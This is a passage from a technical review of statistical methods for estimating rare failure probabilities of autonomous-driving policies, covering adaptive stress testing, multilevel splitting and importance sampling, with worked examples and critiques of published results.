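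Koren and Kochenderfer used this as a second phase, with a fixed amount of training at each starting point. For every search that had found a crash, it improved the best one. In the easy scenario, it brought the results of tree search and deep reinforcement learning close to the maximum score of 0. Go-Explore's result also improved a lot but remained worse than deep reinforcement learning's result without a second phase.

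Some of this improvement may come from extra simulation. The second phase ran for another 100 iterations, with batches ten times as large as in the search. The comparison doesn't include a deep reinforcement learning search with the same total budget. As in the earlier crossing test, the score is also not a true log probability.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

The recording can come from a different simulator than the one in which the adversary trains. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found a crash in a crude, fast simulator, then used that crash as the recording for the backward algorithm in a more detailed one.

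A crash from the crude simulator may not happen in the detailed one. The adversary can often reproduce it there by changing the disturbances slightly, but if the crash exists only because the crude simulator is wrong, the program needs a way to discard it. Koren and colleagues started training ten steps before the end of the recording and moved the start four steps back whenever the adversary caused a crash. If it caused none within a set amount of training, the program moved the start back anyway, and after five such moves in a row it discarded the recording. The first attempts cover only the last few steps, so rejecting a false crash usually takes little computation.

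The method was tested on the pedestrian crossing, again with the modified Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the number of simulator steps before the first crash. "Direct search" means deep reinforcement learning only in the detailed simulator.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, starting from the crude simulator's adversary |
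|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) |
| No filter on noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) |
| No laser-scanner model | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | Not possible |

The savings count only detailed steps. In the third case, the backward algorithm saved 26,200 detailed steps but required 112,000 crude ones, so it reduces total computation only if a crude step takes less than about a quarter as much computation as a detailed one. In the laser-scanner case, it would reduce the total even if both kinds of step took the same amount. Koren and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

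The last column shows the results when training started from the adversary's network from the crude simulator. This was faster in all three cases where it was possible. But Koren and colleagues saw several other cases in which the transferred adversary found no crash, while a fresh one did. They suggest that the transferred adversary had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They advise trying the transferred network first and starting afresh if it fails.

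In these four cases, the "detailed" simulator was still fairly simple. As a proof of concept, the researchers also connected the method to DriveSim, Nvidia's detailed commercial simulator. After 265,450 steps in the crude simulator, the backward algorithm found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The researchers report no direct search in DriveSim, so the saving there is unknown.

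A search that starts from the crude simulator's crashes may also miss failures that have no counterpart there. For example, a simulator without cameras can't produce a crash caused by low sun blinding a camera. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want to find one likely and instructive failure, but they warn that, because of the same bias, using the method to compute a failure probability could seriously underestimate it.

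### Restarting training where testing found trouble

Developers can also use saved states to improve the policy itself, as Wei and colleagues did when they restarted training shortly before a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes RARE, a framework that pauses training at regular intervals to test the policy from a set of archived states. Training then restarts more often from states where the policy does worse than it could. A variant restarts equally often from each archived state but gives more weight in training to experience from the states where the policy underperforms in this way.

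RARE measures the room for improvement by an estimated *regret*:

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s),$$

where $E_\pi(s)$ is the current policy's result from state $s$, such as its probability of reaching the goal, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best result so far from similar states. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time from an icy bend where the best result is 35%, and 60% of the time from a junction where the best is 95%. A rule that looked only at the success rate would send training to the bend. The regret is 0.05 at the bend and 0.35 at the junction, so RARE favours the junction, where there is more to learn.

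Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The game has no other traffic, and the car's acceleration sometimes fails. On one map, the policy trained with RARE reached the finish with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.50 for a standard deep Q-network. On a simpler map, RARE did about as well as the standard methods. These averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal, so they don't measure how often each method fails completely.

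In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) restarted training from *bug states*, in which the policy performs worse than it could. To find them without knowing the best possible result, they compared pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other. For example, removing a car from a scene should not make it harder. If the policy scored lower in the easier version in all of a set number of runs, they counted that version as a bug state.

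During training, each episode has at most a 50% chance of starting from a bug state. The program lowers this chance when the policy's rewards fluctuate strongly, because too much practice on bug states can make the policy forget how to handle ordinary starts. The policy may also overfit if there are only a few bug states.

Two of the six test environments were simplified driving tasks. On the highway, policies trained from bug states had substantially fewer bug states than conventionally trained policies with similar rewards. At the intersection, the number of bug states fell at some reward levels and rose at another. Across all six environments, training from bug states produced high-reward policies slightly less often.

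Eniser and colleagues counted the remaining bug states in the same pool of 500 or 1,000 state pairs from which they had drawn the starting states for training, so a policy could lower its count by learning those particular states without getting better at similar ones. An evaluator would have to test the retrained policy on states not used in its training to rule this out.

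## How do branched runs yield a failure probability?

Go-Explore's crash count can't become a failure rate, but branched runs can yield one if the evaluator gives every continuation the right weight.

### One branch point

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and 10 of them reach a dangerous cut-in. The evaluator takes a snapshot at each cut-in and runs 50 continuations from it, 500 in all. Ten of the continuations (2%) crash, and the 990 episodes without a dangerous cut-in end safely.

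Counting every run equally gives 10 crashes in 990 + 500 = 1,490 runs, or about 0.67%. With a weight of 1/50 for each continuation, the 10 crashes add up to 0.2 episodes out of 1,000, or 0.02%, so the unweighted figure is more than 30 times too high. If the weights are assigned correctly, they add up to the original 1,000 episodes across all 1,490 runs.

Extra continuations improve the estimate only up to a point, because branching does not reduce the 31% relative standard error in the number of cut-ins per 1,000 episodes. The error is larger if some cut-ins are more dangerous than others. Suppose nine out of ten are harmless and the tenth leads to a crash 20% of the time. The average crash probability per cut-in is still 2%, but only 1 episode in 1,000 contains a dangerous cut-in. A batch of 1,000 episodes then has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is zero however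 many continuations the evaluator runs.

### Several thresholds in a row

Multilevel splitting repeats this procedure at a series of danger thresholds. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), a study of rare events in fluid flow, traces the idea to John von Neumann's unpublished work during the Manhattan Project and to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

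Let $B_1$ be the event that an episode passes the first threshold, $B_2$ the event that it passes the second, and so on up to $B_m$, the failure itself. An episode can't pass a threshold without having passed all the earlier ones, so

$$P(B_m) = P(B_1)\,P(B_2 \mid B_1)\cdots P(B_m \mid B_{m-1}).$$

The failure probability is the product of several shares, each of which is the fraction of runs that pass the next threshold among those that passed the previous one. Each share is much larger than the product, so the evaluator can estimate each from a modest number of runs.

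Here is an idealised case with three levels and 1,000 runs per level:

| Level | The 1,000 runs start from | Runs that reach it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 3 s | The beginning | 50 | 5% |
| Time to collision below 1 s | The 50 snapshots at 3 s | 50 | 5% |
| Collision | The 50 snapshots at 1 s | 40 | 4% |

The estimate is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Weighting the runs gives the same number. The evaluator runs 20 continuations from each snapshot at both branchings, so each run at the last level counts as 1/400 of an episode, and the 40 collisions count as 40/400 = 0.1 episodes out of 1,000.

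If all the runs are independent, the squared relative errors of the three shares approximately add up:

$$\frac{0.95}{50} + \frac{0.95}{50} + \frac{0.96}{40} = 0.062.$$

The square root is 0.25, so the estimate has a relative error of about 25%. Plain sampling would need about 160,000 episodes for the same precision, while splitting needs 3,000 runs, 2,000 of which start partway through an episode.

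Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few levels. Plain sampling with 3,000 runs has a relative error of 183%. Splitting those runs evenly between two equally hard levels reduces the error to 36%. Three levels reduce it to 25%, and six to 21%.

The 25% relative error assumes that the runs are independent, but the 1,000 runs at the last level start from only 50 snapshots. Sharing snapshots doesn't increase the error if the chance of a collision is the same from all of them. But suppose a tenth of the snapshots lead to a collision 40% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 4%, but it depends on about five snapshots, and the relative error of the whole estimate rises to about 48%. Plain sampling could match that error with about 43,000 episodes. Even this calculation treats the 50 snapshots as unrelated, although some probably descend from the same episode.

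### Thresholds chosen from the runs

Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance. If they are too far apart, all the runs may fall short of the next one, and if they are too close, the evaluator wastes time on unnecessary stages. *Adaptive* multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007, sets each threshold from the scores of the current runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy adapted it to test whether a car obeys traffic rules.

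The rules are written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. Each rule has a score, called its *robustness*, that is positive while the car obeys the rule and negative once the car has broken it. For the rule "always keep a gap of at least 10 m", the score at one moment is the gap minus 10, and "always" takes the lowest value so far. Gaps of 14, 12, 11 and 13 m give running scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Joining two rules with "and" takes the lower of their scores, and "not" reverses the sign. The program stores intermediate values, so it can update the score at each time step without reprocessing the whole trajectory.

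The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Run 250 complete drives and score each one.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the 25th-safest drive, and discard every drive with that score or a higher one.
3. To replace each discarded drive, pick a survivor at random and copy it up to the first time step at which its score is below the threshold. Simulate the rest with new perception errors.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, the point at which the car breaks the rule.

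The estimated probability is

$$\hat p = \left(\prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N-K_m}{N}\right) \times \text{share of the final runs that break the rule},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $M$ is the number of stages, and $K_m$ is the number of runs discarded at stage $m$. If the program discards 25 of 250 runs each time, every stage multiplies the estimate by 0.9. Reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 87 stages and 2,200 partial runs, on top of the original 250.

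A copy starts just after its parent crossed the threshold, so it has crossed too. It can't cross back, because all four rules that Innes and Ramamoorthy tested begin with "always", and such rules' scores can only fall. A rule such as "eventually leave the overtaking lane" would need different treatment, because its score starts low and rises when the car changes lanes. A copy could therefore start below the threshold and finish above it.

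### A lane change with imperfect perception

In the experiment, each drive lasts 4 s and starts with the tested car travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a stationary obstacle in its lane. A slow vehicle from the same lane cuts into the overtaking lane after 0.6 s, and another merges from the right after 1 s. The tested car uses model-predictive control, so the results don't show how well the method works on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

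Every run used the same starting positions and traffic, and only the perception errors varied. Innes and Ramamoorthy drew these errors from a statistical model of a laser-scanner detector that they had fitted to 65,500 entries of real driving data. For each vehicle, the model simulates whether the detector misses it and, if not, how far off the measured position is. The errors depend on where the vehicle is and how much of it is hidden. Because the runs shared one traffic scene, the resulting probabilities apply only to that scene, and they concern broken traffic rules rather than collisions.

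The table gives violations per million drives, averaged over five repetitions except in the reference column, which comes from 100,000 plain drives.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain sampling, 250 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9,100 | 8,800 | 12,000 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3,600 | 4,700 | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 48 | 350 | 0 |

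They also tried two importance samplers, which draw perception errors from an altered distribution. Both underestimated every probability by a factor of at least a thousand.

Splitting came within about 30% of the reference for the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest rule was seven times too high. The reference for that rule is uncertain, since 48 per million in 100,000 drives is about five violations, but chance alone would hardly explain a difference that large. The printed spread for this estimate is 1,800 per million, five times the mean. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be at most 2.2 times their mean, so the figure is either a misprint or a measure of something else.

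Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that splitting gave better estimates in fewer simulations, but the comparison with plain sampling is uneven. For the safe-distance rule, splitting takes about 45 stages and nearly 1,400 runs, most of them partial. With half that many complete drives, plain sampling would have a standard error of about 3,600 per million. If the printed spread for splitting, 6,200 per million, is a standard deviation, plain sampling would have been better for this rule. For the rarest rule, 1,400 plain drives would probably have produced no violations, so splitting at least showed that violations can happen.

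The method was also sensitive to the number of discarded runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried discarding from 2 to 225 of the 250 runs. For the rule broken least often, discarding very few or very many runs led to many *extinctions*, in which all the remaining runs have the same score, so there is no survivor to copy.

### Splitting whole drives: OpenPilot

Splitting can also work without snapshots. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. OpenPilot detects lanes and vehicles with neural networks and plans with model-predictive control, so it too was not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

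They described each simulation by a list of parameters $x$, which set the starting positions and speeds, the weather, and the behaviour of the five other vehicles. After discarding the safest runs, their program copies the parameters of the survivors and then changes each copy by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a series of small random steps. In the simplest form of this method, the program proposes new parameters $x'$, runs a complete simulation with them, and rejects them if the run doesn't pass the current threshold. Otherwise it accepts them with probability

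$$\min\left(1, \frac{P_0(x')}{P_0(x)}\right),$$

where $P_0$ is the reference distribution. After a rejection it keeps the old parameters. These steps spread the copies over the dangerous runs in proportion to how likely those runs are in traffic. The evaluator needs only one number from each run, its score, but every step requires a full simulation from the start.

Norden and colleagues ran simulations of up to 10 seconds of highway driving in CARLA and counted a failure when the time to collision fell below 0.1 s. Splitting, with 450 initial runs, reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling on the same number of simulations. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues achieved the paper's headline saving of two orders of magnitude by then training an importance sampler on the failures that splitting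 had found.

Norden and colleagues put the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000 simulations, which they convert to one failure per 1,250 miles (2,000 km). This figure includes near misses. The simulated car also lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have, and they acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes.

In one failure, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about where the car ahead was. The planner made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing perception and planning separately would not have revealed this problem.

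In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tried the same kind of whole-run splitting on tasks including CarRacing, a simple reinforcement-learning benchmark in which a car drives around a randomly generated track. They tested two learned drivers that steer from images, and counted a very low total reward as a failure. For each task, they gave plain sampling and splitting the same number of simulations. The relative errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

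| System | Failures per million runs | Error, plain sampling | Error, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, attention-based driver | about 25 | 104% | 101% |
| Racing car, world-model driver | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% |
| Small car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% |

Splitting was far better for the rockets, hardly better for the racing cars, and worse for the hill climber. Sinha and colleagues attribute the hill climber's result to the irregular shape of the set of failure-causing parameters, which small random steps explore poorly. The racing drivers are the closest match here to a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, so developers of such policies shouldn't count on savings like those in the idealised example.

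*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about research on testing driving systems, reports that companies already use subset simulation, another name for this whole-run form of splitting. The practitioners named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation. But the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, since the rocket test had 100 and the racing test only 24.

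### When is the estimate right on average?

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over many independent repetitions of the whole test equals the true probability, even when each repetition uses few runs. It is *consistent* if it approaches the true probability as the number of runs grows, though it can still be wrong on average for any realistic number of runs.

With thresholds fixed in advance, splitting is unbiased, as *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains, crediting the proof to Amrein and Künsch. The adaptive version is harder to analyse, because the thresholds depend on the same runs that provide the estimate. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that it is unbiased too, for any score function and any number of runs. The proof requires several things of the program:

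- It must discard every run that ties with the threshold, and use the actual number of discarded runs in the formula.
- It must branch at the first time step strictly beyond the threshold.
- After branching, it must draw new disturbances from the reference distribution, and the copied state must contain everything that affects the future.

Copying runs can create ties. Suppose a survivor crosses the threshold when its gap drops to 1.2 m, and this is also the smallest gap of its whole drive. If the copy then pulls away, its smallest gap is 1.2 m as well. Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect of mishandling ties on a simple random process with a true probability of 1.2 in 10 billion. The correct program reproduced this value. A version that discarded exactly one run per stage, even when several were tied, gave an estimate almost 100 times too low. Another version, which also allowed branching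 at states exactly on the threshold, gave about half the true value. The errors shrink with shorter time steps because ties become rarer.

An evaluator must also include extinctions in the average, usually as estimates of zero. In another experiment, 38% of the repetitions gave zero, and leaving them out would have raised the average by 60%.

As printed, Innes and Ramamoorthy's procedure discards all runs tied at the threshold and branches only from runs strictly below it. They claim only that the estimate converges as the number of runs grows, but the stronger property should also hold if each copy is complete. Their car tracks other vehicles with a filter that remembers past observations, so each copy has to include the filter's memory.

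Norden and colleagues call their OpenPilot estimate unbiased, but the analysis they cite assumes that every replacement is an independent draw from all the runs beyond the threshold. Their method copies a run and changes it in a few small random steps, which only approximates such a draw. The proof by Bréhier and colleagues doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased either, because it is meant for branching in mid-run. It is safer to call the estimate consistent, and even that requires the random steps to explore the dangerous region properly.

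### Why a single estimate can still be far off

An unbiased method can give a poor estimate nearly every time if rare, very large estimates bring the average up to the true value. Bréhier and colleagues show this with a particle that moves at random between two valleys connected by two channels. They estimated the probability that it reaches the far valley before falling back into the near one, using 100 runs per repetition.

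When the score was the distance from the starting valley, about half the successful repetitions used each channel, and the average estimate over six million repetitions was 6.2 in 100 billion. When the score was the particle's horizontal position, only about 4 in 10,000 successful repetitions went entirely through the upper channel, but their estimates were thousands of times larger than the rest and made up about three quarters of the average. An evaluator who repeated the test ten times with this score would almost certainly miss these rare repetitions and report about a quarter of the true probability. The ten results would agree fairly well with one another, so the error would be hard to notice.

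A driving policy can also fail through more than one channel. Suppose most of its failures are slow drifts out of the lane, but the evaluator scores runs by time to collision. On a quiet road, a drifting car has no other car nearby to hit, so the program ranks its run among the safest and discards it. Occasionally a drifting run survives because another car happens to be close, and that repetition gives a huge estimate of the failure probability. The other repetitions give small estimates that cover only collisions.

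The ideal score is the probability of failure from the current state, called the *committor*. It gives the same value to a drift and a cut-in that are equally likely to end in failure. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that results agreed with the theory when they used the committor and departed from it significantly with other scores. Nobody knows the committor of a real driving policy, since knowing it would mean already knowing the failure probability. A critic from reinforcement learning might provide a rough substitute. If the critic is inaccurate, the estimated failure probability becomes less precise but stays unbiased, as long as every actual failure counts as beyond the last threshold.

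Shared ancestry is another source of error. After many rounds of discarding and copying, the final runs may all descend from a handful of the original ones. In one example from Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final runs came from two ancestors. Twenty crashes from two ancestors are much weaker evidence than 20 independent crashes, and they may all belong to one failure mode. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) applies splitting to extreme events in a simple model of the atmosphere, and its program stops early if all the active runs descend from a single ancestor.

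In the lane-change experiment, with 250 runs and 10% discarded per stage, the ideal relative error for the safe-distance rule would be about 14%, but the reported spread is 70% of the estimate. An imperfect score and shared ancestry would both cause this kind of loss of precision, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Copies also need enough time and randomness to diverge from their parents. Suppose the only disturbance is the other car's acceleration, which typically varies by 1 m/s². That changes the car's position by 4.5 cm over 0.3 s and by 2 m over 2 s. If the program branches 0.3 s before the closest approach, the copies will all have nearly the same smallest gap as the parent. Few of them, and possibly none, will reach a threshold 50 cm closer. Branching earlier leaves more time, but then some copies will never reach the threshold that their parent crossed.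 *Bringing statistics to storylines* therefore branches at the first crossing, the earliest moment at which every copy is certain to have reached the threshold.

To detect these problems, Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the whole test with several different scores. Every score should give the same answer on average, so if the confidence intervals don't overlap, the evaluator needs more repetitions. In their hardest version of the two-channel problem, the intervals for three scores still didn't all overlap after six million repetitions.

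## How does importance sampling reach rare events, and when does it mislead?

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs episodes in traffic made more dangerous than normal, then weights each episode to correct for the exaggeration. The altered traffic model is called the *proposal distribution*. Unlike multilevel splitting, importance sampling does not copy runs.

### The weighted estimator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$ under the reference distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

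$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from $q$, so the evaluator can estimate it from $N$ such episodes:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

In the earlier example, 1 episode in 100 contains a close cut-in, and 1 in 100 close cut-ins ends in a collision. If the proposal puts a close cut-in into half of all episodes, each of those episodes has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Ten thousand episodes then produce about 50 collisions, and the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true collision rate. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would produce one collision on average and have a relative error of 100%.

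The derivation divides by $q(x)$, so it works only if $q(x) > 0$ for every failure that is possible under the reference distribution. If the proposal never produces a slow drift out of the lane, the estimate omits drifts, however many episodes the evaluator runs. The proposal can leave out harmless episodes, because $I(x)$ is 0 for them. An ideal proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the reference distribution. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

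### Why weights collapse over a long drive

The probability of a sequence of disturbances is a product over time steps, and so is the weight:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in any given second with probability 0.01, and the policy crashes only if this happens in the 60th second, just after a cut-in. The true crash probability is therefore 0.01. A poorly chosen proposal raises the probability of hard braking to 0.1 in all 60 seconds. Now 10% of episodes end in a crash, so the weights of the crashes should average 0.1.

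The decisive second multiplies a crash's weight by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Each of the other 59 seconds multiplies it by 0.1 if the car brakes hard and by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 if it doesn't. A typical crash includes about six irrelevant hard brakings and has a weight of 0.000016. About one crash in 500 includes none and has a weight of 28, and these crashes account for 55% of the estimate. A batch with 100 crashes has an 82% chance of containing none of these high-weight crashes, in which case the estimate averages less than half the true value. When a few runs carry nearly all the weight, the weights have *collapsed*.

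If the proposal changes the braking probability only in the 60th second, the other 59 factors are 1, so every crash has a weight of 0.1. The evaluator gets the same number of crashes, without the random variation in their weights.

### Learning a proposal from the most dangerous runs

O'Kelly and colleagues avoided step-by-step weights by altering only what is fixed at the start of an episode. They simulated a 2 km stretch of California highway with the tested car and five others. The proposal could change the other cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 numbers in the neural network that imitated human driving. The search space had about 500 dimensions.

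They learned the proposal by the *cross-entropy method*, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of episodes from the current proposal.
2. Rank them by their shortest time to collision and keep the most dangerous share, for example 1%.
3. Weight each of these episodes by $p/q$, to correct for how common the current proposal has made it.
4. Adjust the proposal so that it produces episodes like these more often.

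As the proposal becomes more dangerous, the worst 1% of its samples also become more dangerous, until they reach the evaluator's danger threshold. The evaluator then draws a fresh sample from the final proposal and computes the weighted estimate.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two policies, neither trained by reinforcement learning. One used laser scanning and had learned by imitation, and the other was an end-to-end network that drove from camera images. Sampling from the learned proposal distributions produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, partly by boxing in the tested car and making the cars behind it 20% faster. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold such as 0.14 s. Because the program measured this time from the centre of the tested car, many of the most extreme events were sideswipes.

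For the laser-scanning policy, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave an estimated probability of 19.8 per million for a time to collision below 0.14 s, with a standard error of 8.9 per million. The same number of plain runs had a standard error of 14.1 per million. But learning the proposal had taken another 100 batches of 5,000 episodes. If all 600,000 episodes had been plain runs, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, so the method is worthwhile here only if the evaluator can reuse the proposal.

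At a threshold of 0.19 s, sampling from the proposal gave an estimate of 1,080 per million (standard error 95), while 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 (standard error 32). The difference of about two and a half standard errors may be chance, but a proposal that rarely samples some of the dangerous traffic would also give a low estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues had narrowed the search to keep the weights stable and the other drivers realistic, which limits how much the proposal can favour unusual failures.

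### Adversarial traffic, one manoeuvre at a time

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2021) describes a test that alters other drivers' behaviour mid-episode, but only at critical moments. The researchers first built a reference distribution from recorded highway driving. Each second, every simulated car makes one of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), chosen with the frequency found in the recordings.

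Their program then computes the *criticality* of each manoeuvre by every nearby car:

$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{manoeuvre}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{manoeuvre}).$$

The first factor comes from the recordings. Because the tested policy may be a black box, the program estimates the second factor with a stand-in for the tested car, built from standard car-following and lane-changing formulas. A moment is critical if any car's total criticality exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. The program alters only the behaviour of the car with the highest total. This car behaves normally with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to that manoeuvre's criticality.

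For example, suppose a car in the next lane would normally merge with probability 0.01, and only the merge can lead to a crash. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, it merges with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.505. The weight is then 0.01/0.505 ≈ 0.02 if it merges and 0.99/0.495 = 2 if it stays in its lane. Mixing in normal behaviour keeps every manoeuvre possible, even where the stand-in's estimate of the danger is wrong, and it limits the factor at any one moment to at most $1/\varepsilon$.

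The program altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. The table gives the number of 400 m tests needed to narrow the confidence interval to ±30% of the estimate.

| Policy under test | Plain sampling | Altered traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| Trained by deep reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |

These ratios vary considerably from run to run. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$. The learned policy needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, which would put the ratio between 15,000 and 62,000. For the rule-based policy, the averages imply ratios of only about 240 to 390.

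In the altered traffic, the learned policy crashed in 4.6% of tests. After weighting, its crash rate was about one in 6 million tests, so the unweighted figure was nearly 300,000 times too high. Feng and colleagues also compared the weighted rates of five types of crash with those from plain sampling, and all five agreed within the precision of the test. This is useful evidence that the method didn't miss a failure mode, although it could still have missed a rare one within one of the five types.

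Both columns of the table use the same simulated traffic, so the ratios measure savings in computation and don't show that the traffic is realistic. The recordings contain about 14,000 lane changes, made on dry highways in daylight. A type of cut-in that makes up one in 100,000 lane changes has an 87% chance of not appearing in the recordings. If the traffic model gives it a probability of zero, neither plain sampling nor importance sampling will ever test it.

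### Training the traffic, and a real car on a track

Even sparse alterations add up on a long trip. The program altered five or six manoeuvres per mile, or one or two in a 400 m test. At that rate a 25 km trip would contain 80 to 100 alterations, and with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 the weight could in principle reach $2^{80}$ to $2^{100}$.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of an adversarial manoeuvre at each critical moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all of its data comes from uneventful driving. Their "dense" version removes the uncritical time steps and trains on the rest. In a preliminary experiment that aimed only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes, whereas the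 same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

To estimate crash rates, the network receives a reward of 0 for an episode without a crash. For a crash it receives

$$-\,w_{\text{trained}}(x) \times w_{\text{data}}(x),$$

where the first weight belongs to the proposal in training and the second to the proposal that generated the data. On average, this reward equals minus the mean square of the weighted crash outcomes, so maximising it minimises the variance of the estimate. Causing more crashes is not the goal in itself.

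Feng, Sun and colleagues also tried generating the data with the proposal while it was being trained. The number of crashes rose, but the estimated crash rate was too low. One likely reason is that once the network stops producing a certain kind of crash, those crashes disappear from its data, and their large weights can no longer lower the reward. They avoided the problem by generating all the data with a fixed proposal.

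The table compares the numbers of tests needed for the same 30% precision. The highway simulations tested a rule-based driver.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
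| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The same traffic also worked for a second driving policy without retraining, with a ratio of about 1,000.

In the track tests, Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove a real Lincoln on an otherwise empty track. SUMO simulated the surrounding traffic and exchanged position data with the car, so Autoware reacted to the virtual vehicles as if they were there. This setup tests the car's computing delays, steering and brakes without any risk of a real collision. It doesn't test whether the car's sensors would have detected the other vehicles.

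Nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track, so the plain-sampling figures for the tracks must come from a calculation or a simulation. With so few real tests, some failures may also never appear. A failure mode that occurs in 1% of tests with the trained traffic has a 21% chance of not appearing in 156 tests, and a 31% chance of not appearing in 117. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's press release, reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which is a factor of 10,000, but its full headline gives a factor of one thousand.

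### Learning from the policy's weaker past

Earlier versions of a policy trained by reinforcement learning fail more often than the finished one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used failures from training to predict where the finished policy would fail. They tested such a policy in TORCS, a racing simulator, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. The proposal distribution, from which they drew test cases, changed only the shape of the track.

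Their predictor is a neural network that takes the track and the stage of training as input and outputs a probability of failure $f(x)$. Because the outcome also depends on randomness that the evaluator doesn't control, the best proposal isn't proportional to $f$ itself. It is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

Suppose two tracks are equally common, and the policy fails on the first 1% of the time and on the second 0.01% of the time. The best proposal chooses the first track ten times as often as the second, although the policy fails on it a hundred times as often. The program draws from this proposal by generating ordinary tracks and accepting each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ until it accepts one. Rejecting a track takes almost no computation, because the program evaluates the predictor without simulating a drive.

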